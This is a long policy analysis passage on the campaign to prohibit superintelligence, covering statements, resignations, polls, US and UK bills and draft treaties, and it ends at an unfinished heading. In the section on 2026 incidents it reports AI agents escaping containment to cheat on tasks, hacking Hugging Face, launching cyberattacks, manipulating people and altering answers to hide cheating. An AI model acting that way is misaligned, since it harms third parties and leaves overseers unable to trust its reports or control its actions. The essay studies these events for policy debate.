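Most of the evidence that building superintelligence is losing legitimacy comes from companies, their employees and individual legislators. In Nadelmann's scheme, governments show a change of stage when those that took part openly begin to withdraw or make excuses. None of the main government sponsors has renounced the attempt to build superintelligence or cancelled its support because it considers the attempt wrong.

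Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" may have been a defensive move. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". At about the same time, Trump praised technology executives for signing a "morally binding" pact to regulate themselves. Both suggest that his administration felt some pressure to justify the industry. But officials usually start to play down their part in an activity when it is losing legitimacy, and Trump responded to the criticism by promoting AI under a grander name.

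## Has building superintelligence been redefined as an evil?

Stage two involves moral entrepreneurs as well as governments, and the moral entrepreneurs must condemn the activity itself, however carefully anyone does it. Critics of superintelligence now ask for far more than they did in 2023, when the people building AI signed the best-known warning about it.

### From a warning to a demand for prohibition

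That warning was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible. The companies risked little because the signatories didn't blame anyone or ask anyone to stop.

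In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers using anything like present methods could not control a superintelligence's goals, and that it would kill everyone on Earth. On this view, no company today can build superintelligence carefully enough. But they condemned the use of methods that nobody properly understands, not superintelligence itself.

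The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among the first to sign, with five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

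The Future of Life Institute has published more than one count of signatures. The statement's own page has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015. The larger number is probably the later one, because that list also includes a declaration from March 2026. Both numbers are modest for a worldwide appeal and less impressive than the signatories themselves. British abolitionists collected roughly 400,000 signatures in 1792 from a much smaller population.

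The March declaration, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out of a meeting of about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans that January. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the guests included church leaders, conservative academics and trade unionists, and they did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The declaration repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence, with the same two conditions, and 908 individuals and 313 organizations support it.

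But that demand is only one of the declaration's 33 principles. Others concern children, monopolies, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, and an organization may have signed mainly for one of those. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, said it supported the spirit of the principles and added a list about workers' rights. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also signed, although Microsoft had set up its own superintelligence team a few months earlier. He may sincerely believe that his team meets the conditions, but if he can sign the declaration while running such a team, it does not condemn building superintelligence very strongly.

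On 15 September 2026 the coalition held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 650 participants, and the speakers included Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders. Javaid (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs*, reported that the aim was to get Congress to act faster to limit AI's impact. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* described the assembly as pressing for "guardrails", a term that implies AI development would continue within limits.

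### Who are the moral entrepreneurs?

Legal scholars, one of the groups Nadelmann named, seem to have had a small part in redefining superintelligence as an evil, and scientists have taken their place. This is probably because the case depends on a forecast. An eighteenth-century jurist could call the slave trade contrary to natural law without any technical knowledge, but whether a superintelligence would escape control is partly a technical question, so the public looks to people who understand the technology. Other scientists can contradict these experts more easily than anyone can contradict a bishop who calls something a sin.

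Several of these scientists are also repentant participants. The abolitionist John Newton, a former slave-ship captain, published a confession of his part in the slave trade in 1788. Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) is a similar confession, addressed to the researchers he trained. He admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and says he could no longer play them down once ChatGPT came out. But Newton was confessing his part in suffering he had seen, while Bengio mostly confesses to having helped create a risk.

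Religious bodies have taken part, but mainly on related questions. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. In July 2026 the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war, which Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes as an outgrowth of the encyclical. The laureates wanted to slow the AI race, but their proposed treaty would prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). Such a treaty would restrict one use of AI, and presumably only when the integration was reckless.

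The politicians come from both left and right and object to different things. Sanders attacks the power of the companies' owners. Bannon has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn introduced legislation to restrict its use in fields such as medicine and banking, according to the magazine Responsible Statecraft. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. But in his accompanying comment, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he asked developers and policymakers only to consider the potential danger, which a regulator could do without prohibiting anything.

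The laboratories' own staff are the least expected group. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable mass statements or resignations over safety from such companies since 2023.

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew the most attention. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September and gave up his equity to do so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he urged other researchers to think twice about their work. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini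 (2026), who complained that he did not explain what anyone should do about the danger.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both.

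### Did the incidents of 2026 work as a shock event?

Campaigners against superintelligence had lacked a recent, visible harm of the kind that opponents of cluster munitions could point to in Lebanon. The incidents of 2026 partly filled that gap. During a test that summer, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of agents took part and that Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. In September Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* describes the result as a "global awakening".

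The staff letter, the Security Council briefing and Sanders's proposal for a ban all came in the following weeks. Apart from Sanders's proposal, most of what people asked for after the incidents was milder than what the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2025. The staff wanted a way to pace development. In October, 400 scientists called for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge led by online video makers with over 300 million subscribers between them, calls for a "global slowdown through international agreements".

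Even the Future of Life Institute turned to regulation. In September its president, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *Statement* (2026) that the companies' products were "escaping containment and committing crimes". He asked every country to require licenses, impose legal liability, exclude unsafe companies from the market, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI systems that improve themselves. Only the halt is a prohibition, though he may have asked for the other measures simply because he thought they could be achieved sooner.

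The nature of the incidents probably explains much of this. Unexploded bomblets in Lebanon were a predictable result of using the weapon as its makers intended, so people blamed the weapon itself. The AI agents acted against instructions, and the worst episode began in a test. People who hear about such an incident may conclude that nobody should build these systems, but they may just as easily conclude that developers need better containment. The main victim was also a technology company, and a breached server cannot turn people against AI the way pictures of injured children turned them against cluster munitions.

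The incidents were more useful as evidence. Before 2026, a government could dismiss loss of control as science fiction, as most governments had once dismissed blinding lasers. That is much harder to do now that AI agents have broken into a real company's systems.

### How much of the public wants a ban?

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) provides the most specific recent figures. It surveyed 1,004 likely US voters through web panels on 19 and 20 February 2026 and weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and presidential vote. When asked to choose between opposing statements, 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe.

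The size of the majority depends on which policy people are asked to support. Aguirre told the New Orleans meeting that 95 percent of Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated, according to *Keep the Future Human*. In the February poll, 80 percent chose to keep humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10 percent chose fast and lightly regulated AI. Prohibition had the smallest majority, though 69 percent is still large. The questions differ in too many ways to measure the effect of wording exactly.

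The phrase "until proven safe" also makes agreement easy, because few people want to say they favour something unproven and dangerous. A question that mentioned China, or cures that might be delayed, would probably get a lower figure. An earlier poll by the institute, of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, found 64 percent against developing superhuman AI for now. That figure combined people who wanted it delayed until proven safe with people who never wanted it developed. Only the second group clearly objects to the activity itself, since the first sees a danger that might be removed.

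All these polls had a sponsor that campaigns for a ban, and they covered only the United States. They also don't show how much respondents care. After the November midterms, Kleinman (2026), the institute's head of American policy, claimed victory for the "pro-human movement" in *Statement* because candidates who had run on regulating AI did well. He listed the voters' grievances as AI companions for children, the replacement of workers, and data centres that local people did not want, but did not mention superintelligence.

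### Is the language of evil or of danger?

Most of the prominent critics speak of danger. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," Coxon wrote. Benton accused AI companies of being on track to impose an "unprecedented level of risk" on society and concluded that the world needs much more preparation. It makes sense to call for preparation for a danger, but it would be odd to do so for an evil such as the slave trade.

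Bengio is a particularly clear case because he is trying to build a safe alternative. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop AI that will not scheme against people, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. In the interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin he believed an honest predicting system could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design is technically sound or will arrive in time. If it worked, though, it would remove Bengio's main objection to superintelligence.

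Other critics accuse people of wrongdoing. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) accuses billionaires of "treating the entire world as a laboratory" with the public as test subjects. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, calls the builders "AI oligarchs" and proposes a permanent ban. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than Coxon's resignation, and titled his essay "Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay." The staff had meant to give a candid estimate, but Newport treated it as a threat.

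The two kinds of language overlap more than they seem to. People can think it wrong to expose others to a serious risk without their consent, even if no harm follows. Most people condemn drunk drivers even when they get home safely, and the drivers can still be punished. Many Americans once treated drunk driving as bad luck or bad judgement, and campaigners in the 1980s helped to change that view. People could likewise come to see building superintelligence as wrong, even if everyone kept talking about risk.

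The 2025 statement already contains part of this argument, because it demands public buy-in as well as scientific consensus on safety. On the signatories' view, a company that had solved every safety problem would still be wrong to build superintelligence against the public's wishes. This is the closest the main coalition comes to condemning the work regardless of how carefully it is done. The objection is still conditional, since the public could consent, whereas abolitionists would have opposed the slave trade however Britain voted.

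On the strict reading of stage two, redefinition has started but is incomplete. A substantial and varied group of people in several countries says that nobody should build superintelligence now, but few of them say that nobody should ever build it. Critics who object to superintelligence because it is dangerous have to keep showing that the danger remains, and a company with good test results can claim that it has passed. If critics persuaded the public that the race itself is wrong, better test results would not be a sufficient answer.

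### The case against stigma

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has compared a ban on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody had built one then, so legislators would have had to guess at the hazards and the remedies. Engineers later made jet travel very safe by building engines, studying the failures and correcting the faults. A society that had made this work disgraceful in 1920 would have lost both jet aircraft and the people who made them safe.

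The comparison depends on people surviving the failures. After a jet crashes, investigators can study the wreckage and tell other airlines what went wrong, but the critics fear a superintelligence failure that leaves nobody able to correct it. The comparison with 1920 has also weakened, because no company then was publishing target dates for a jet engine, while OpenAI has announced one for an automated AI researcher. LeCun still has a strong point that rules written around today's methods may fit badly if superintelligence comes from different ones.

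Another objection is that a ban would forgo enormous benefits. If superintelligence could cure diseases that now kill millions of people a year, even a short delay would mean many more deaths, and those deaths would matter as much as deaths from any accident. The Daily Wire reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a broader version of this argument about AI to foreign officials at a meeting with the Trump administration: "The worst outcome is you don't take advantage of it."

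Supporters of a prohibition reply that most of the benefits do not require superintelligence. The 2025 statement acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and Aguirre says that controllable tools can cure diseases. They could be right, but nobody knows how much medicine would gain from tools alone, and the campaigners have an interest in making the loss look small. Their better argument is that delayed benefits can still arrive, while extinction is permanent. Its strength depends on the probability of extinction, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a personal estimate.

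The objection that applies most directly to stigma is that it would favour reckless actors, because shame works best on people with a conscience. If the most careful researchers take Bengio's advice and leave, the companies will keep their computers and hire replacements who worry less. The same could happen between countries. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the idea of a moratorium "idiocy" in March 2026 because it would let China move faster. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, argued that the real threat to safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

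Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with their main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He also rejects the claim that one company or country must win the race, because he believes none of them is prepared to build AI safely. Coxon told Axios that the atmosphere at Anthropic sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

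Benton went to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. His choice suggests a way to leave without simply handing the work to someone less careful, but it helps only if the companies give such organizations access and take notice of what they find. Warner's argument about China is strong against a ban in one country but much weaker against a global ban.

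Some sceptics think the talk of doom is a form of advertising. Axios reports their argument that it adds to the hype around AI and distracts from harms on a human scale. Saying that a product might end the world does make it sound valuable. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and he gave up his equity, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. The suspicion is more plausible when a chief executive gives the warning and then asks investors for more money.

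### Has open involvement become shameful?

Company leaders have begun to make excuses. According to Bengio, they admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race, and each American company claims that only it would deploy the most advanced systems morally. Like the American excuses for keeping land mines in South Korea, these suggest that the leaders recognize a norm against racing towards superintelligence, although they may not accept a norm against building it.

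They have faced few consequences for breaking it. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council, and Bengio says their speeches were very similar to his own. Their invitation to speak about a danger they are helping to create shows that diplomats still treat them as experts whose cooperation they need.

The position of staff is more mixed. The 1,100 who signed the July letter publicly expressed worry about their own industry, and most presumably kept working in it. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for controlling superintelligence, but in the same message he said he believed it was trying its best. Coxon told *Time* that his former colleagues were almost resigned to the race and determined to make their own part of it as safe as they could. This unease has led a few people to give up money and careers. But even Bengio,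 when he asked researchers to leave, wrote that he did not mean to judge those who stay, which suggests that the movement has not made the work shameful.

Stage two depends most on governments, which have moved the least toward treating the building of superintelligence as an evil. The Trump administration invited Altman, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk to make the industry's case to officials from other countries. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI while other leaders at the United Nations were asking for controls.

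## Is there a campaign to make it a crime everywhere?

In stage three, campaigners demand a criminal law, ask every state to adopt it, and seek an international convention. Most opponents of superintelligence used to ask for less. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, called for a prohibition but did not specify who should face prison or in which countries. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London each introduced a bill that would create new crimes and require their government to seek a worldwide ban.

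### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill on 23 September. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence in the United States. It would also halt work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. The halt would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release.

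The bill therefore combines a prohibition with a licensing system for work that falls just short of what it prohibits. The prohibition is unconditional, so it goes further than the temporary one in the 2025 statement. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, violating either the pause or the ban can bring up to 20 years in prison. In principle, an engineer could go to prison for training a large but unremarkable model during the pause.

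The sponsors argue they are holding companies to their own promises. Bernie Sanders's Senate office cites promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely, and a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. It accuses all three of failing to take meaningful steps to honour them. This is a good argument for binding rules, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. But it supports the pause better than the permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards.

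The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The summary lists export controls among the means of preventing its development "anywhere in the world". These controls could pressure countries that refused to sign, so the bill would direct the United States to act as a sponsoring power.

Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Neither argued for a permanent ban in these comments.

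Other people who worry about AI did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plans, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a rival bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams says would provide for voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents.

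The bill never had much chance in the present Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, when the members elected in the November midterms take their seats. President Trump will still be in office, and Congress can override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

After the midterms, the Future of Life Institute claimed a victory for candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Several prominent Democrats have also proposed regulation. In September, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Even a Congress eager to act might prefer their approach to Sanders's.

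### Would the American ban cover systems that already exist?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their early summary covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

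A chess program meets neither definition because its range is too narrow. But a frontier model of 2026 can write software, translate, solve mathematical problems and answer medical questions at least as well as most people, so the early wording would very probably cover it. The new agency would then have to supervise the model's destruction.

The later wording gives developers more room because a model must beat people, not just match them, and must do so in "most" domains rather than "a broad range". A court would still have to decide which people to compare the model with. A model may draft a contract better than the average adult but worse than a good solicitor. There is also no agreed list of cognitive tasks for defining "most", and a model would do much better on a list of written exams than on one that included running a nursery class. If the comparison were with average adults on mainly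 written tasks, prosecutors could argue that current models already qualify. They would have a much weaker case if the model had to beat specialists at their whole jobs.

The alternative test, whether a system could disempower humanity, avoids these disputes. But Hernandez's objection to outcome-based definitions still applies, because nobody could safely confirm that a system could do this.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch. The difference matters because some existing systems already deceive people, and the bill would ban them if Casar described the clause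 correctly. According to Axios, OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating during the attack on Hugging Face and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

The pause would affect existing products less directly, by stopping work on their successors. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the threshold is low by current standards. Casar is right that the bill would not pause all AI, since a small model for reading X-rays would fall far below the threshold. Schlangen's complaint in Reason that the bill would criminalize today's AI is fair if it refers to the early definition or to the precursor clause as Casar described it, but more doubtful if it refers to the main definition in the bill as introduced.

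### The British bill

On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion as "Artificial superintelligence", and the bill's title in Parliament is the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Many accounts call it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which is the title of the draft by ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write the draft and describes a domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement".

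Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. MPs can introduce such a bill with only a title and a summary, so any text Parliament debated could differ from ControlAI's draft. But the draft shows in detail how a law might make building superintelligence a crime.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can cause serious damage to British security because it can neutralize, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally tried to develop such a system, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. After a conviction, the court would normally have to order the destruction of the relevant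 models, code and hardware.

The definition alone would be hard to apply before a catastrophe, so the draft also makes earlier steps criminal. It names four "precursor skills", each exercised without meaningful human control: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies. Work designed to materially improve any of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Automating AI research would be a separate offence, also with a maximum sentence of life. OpenAI staff who worked in Britain on the company's planned automated AI researcher would be committing a crime. Neither the expected benefits nor the company's own safety code would be a defence.

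Prosecutors could use these offences much sooner than a ban on superintelligence alone, but the offences would also cover people who are not trying to build it. The draft has no general exemption for defensive research, so the offences could cover a security firm that trains a model to break into networks to find its clients' weaknesses. The draft does require ministers to keep the burden of prescribed precautions proportionate to the risk. It also binds the Crown, so the British state could not build superintelligence either.

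The draft applies only to work done at least partly in Britain. A company such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could therefore move its researchers to California, much as Nadelmann's traders move to a country where their trade is still legal. For this reason, the draft would require the home secretary to seek a treaty prohibiting superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and measures "to induce the accession of non-parties". Ministers would have to convene an international meeting on the treaty's subject at least every six months.

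On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted him to build "a coalition of the willing". The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, 15 former ministers, and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

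The government declined to support the bill. It was considering narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). In October, Breese quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks legislation, a bill like Sobel's is unlikely to go further unless it is near the top of the day's agenda or nobody objects. Sobel wrote that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", which it could do without becoming law.

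### How many lawmakers support a ban?

More UK lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign than support a ban. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the campaign had the support of more than 125 lawmakers, and Sobel gave a similar figure when he argued for his bill. But ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", although it calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security. The letter to Burnham, signed by about one in twenty members of the two houses of Parliament, is a better measure of support for a ban.

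*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about three full-time policy advisers started with no contacts in December 2024 and collected 125 signatures in sixteen months. Most came from meetings with lawmakers. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, but these added only five to ten supporters, according to the evaluation. The evaluation favours giving the group more money. Its numbers suggest that the operation is efficient and that a small professional staff has driven the campaign, whereas the abolitionists of 1792 relied on mass petitions.

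The group also led efforts to get superintelligence debated in Parliament. In March 2026, its supporters in the Commons proposed an amendment to a government bill that would have created legal powers against catastrophic AI risk. The House of Lords had held two debates that January. In the first, Lord Fairfax feared that Britain might have only about five years to act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026*. In its reply to the second, the government called AI "a driver of national renewal" and said it aimed to lead in developing it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

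In Canada, supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* want the country to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators supported the statement at its launch, according to the AI Governance Tracker. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so a single party may account for much of that number. ControlAI had briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in a little over nine months.

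The campaign is much smaller elsewhere. In April 2026 ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany named one supporter and said that "Canada should negotiate" the treaty, evidently because somebody had copied the Canadian text. In the United States, ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials in favour of a prohibition. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* names the United States, Canada and Germany as countries where the group is expanding. All three are Western allies, and a worldwide ban would also need China to take part.

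### The draft treaties

Campaigners began drafting a convention well before these bills. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, and Akash Wasil published *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main rule would forbid anyone from developing an AI system using more than an agreed amount of computation. Countries that joined would also prepare and test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and promise to avoid an arms race. Miotti and Wasil left most of the enforcement to an international agency that governments would negotiate later.

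The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft is much more detailed. It would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold for Sanders's pause, and would allow runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> only under monitoring. It would also forbid some research, including work on more efficient training methods, because such methods would erode the cap. This addresses a serious weakness of compute limits, but it extends the ban to some ideas.

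To verify the limits, governments would track advanced AI chips and bring any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors into declared facilities. That threshold is far below the capacity of a commercial data centre. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Research is harder to monitor because a few people can do it with little equipment, so the draft relies more on interviews and whistleblowers for that.

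The institute wants the United States and China to lead the coalition that enforces the agreement. An international technical body would verify compliance, and each government would apply the rules at home. The draft also allows drastic action against a country that keeps trying to build superintelligence. It is therefore much closer to the coercive side of Nadelmann's theory than the 2023 text is, but it depends on the cooperation of the two countries with the most to give up.

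ControlAI has also moved away from relying on a compute cap. Its British draft treats computing power as one of several precursors that officials would monitor or restrict. In June 2026 the magazine Persuasion published another treaty proposal, though reports differ on who wrote it. No government has adopted any of these texts as its negotiating position.

### Does stage three need a sponsoring power?

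Andreas and Nadelmann describe stage three as involving both private campaigners and governments, typically governments with great influence over the activity. It is therefore unclear whether the stage can begin before a government joins the campaign.

The British and American precedents suggest that stage three cannot begin until a government takes up the cause. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson went to Paris in 1789 and spent months trying, and failing, to persuade the revolutionaries to end France's slave trade. The international campaign made progress only after Britain had banned its own trade and begun pressing other countries. Christian groups had campaigned against opium for about thirty years before the United States convened the Shanghai conference of 1909. If stage three began for the slave trade and opium only when a government took up the cause, the same test should apply to superintelligence,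 and no government has yet taken up a ban.

The campaign against alcohol, however, is evidence that a campaign for global prohibition doesn't need a great power behind it. The World League against Alcoholism sent speakers abroad and sought prohibition in every country, although no great power was pressing other states to adopt it. The campaign's failure seems a poor reason to deny that it sought global prohibition. Nadelmann also wrote that in this stage the proponents "begin to agitate actively", which private groups and legislators can do.

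The alcohol case is the better guide to when stage three begins, and the British and American cases show what it takes to complete it. The campaign against superintelligence has entered this stage, since there is now an organized demand for criminal laws everywhere and for a convention. It is still at an early point because no government promotes such a convention abroad.

The campaigners seem to think they need a government's support. Sanders and Casar would make a worldwide ban official American policy, Sobel's supporters asked Burnham to assemble a coalition, and the Canadian statement calls on Canada to negotiate. Of these three countries, only the United States has as much influence over AI as Britain had over the slave trade. Its president told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call, and repeated his opposition to a "globalist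 scheme to control" AI. For now, the United States is both the obvious country to sponsor a ban and the most important holdout, and other countries have no practical way to force it to comply.

Supporters of a ban also disagree with parts of the industry about whether a country should act before there is a treaty. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. ControlAI would start with national laws, an approach that has some historical precedent. Britain banned its own slave trade before pressing other countries to do the same, and Norway suspended its use of cluster munitions before the treaty. Acting first gave both governments credibility. But neither believed that a rival could gain permanent dominance by continuing, whereas Trump appears to believe that a rival could do so with superintelligence.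 A simultaneous agreement between the United States and China, of the kind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, would address that fear better than a national ban, though it is much harder to start.

A less powerful country could still try to lead. In the Lords debate of 29 January, a speaker cited the committee under Mary Warnock that proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos in the 1980s, well before scientists could keep embryos alive that long (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026*). Britain put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it without a great power forcing them to. This is probably the best precedent for British leadership.

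However, the embryo rule initially restricted almost no research. In 2016 scientists kept embryos alive for nearly two weeks, and calls to relax the limit grew. Five years later the main international society for stem cell research stopped treating it as an absolute bar. The rule also set its limit in days, which anyone could count. A ban on superintelligence would restrict valuable work from the start, and its supporters have not agreed on a comparable measure.

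Burnham has offered to lead an international effort, but not for a ban. On 30 November he warned that AI able to improve itself without human control would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point", and said he would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. A developer could meet all of these conditions while trying to build superintelligence.

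The compact could still help the campaign by bringing together the governments whose agreement the campaign needs. International drug control, for example, began as regulation and grew into prohibition. But that took half a century and depended on a determined American government. Ministers who sign the compact may also feel they have already answered the demand for a ban.

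## Are governments moving towards prohibition or towards regulation?

The closest thing governments have to a common position on frontier AI is a statement that Norway and Finland led in September 2026. It calls for testing, shared reports of accidents and perhaps a new international institution. These are all forms of regulation, although some would also help a government enforce a ban.

### What the Norway-Finland call asks for

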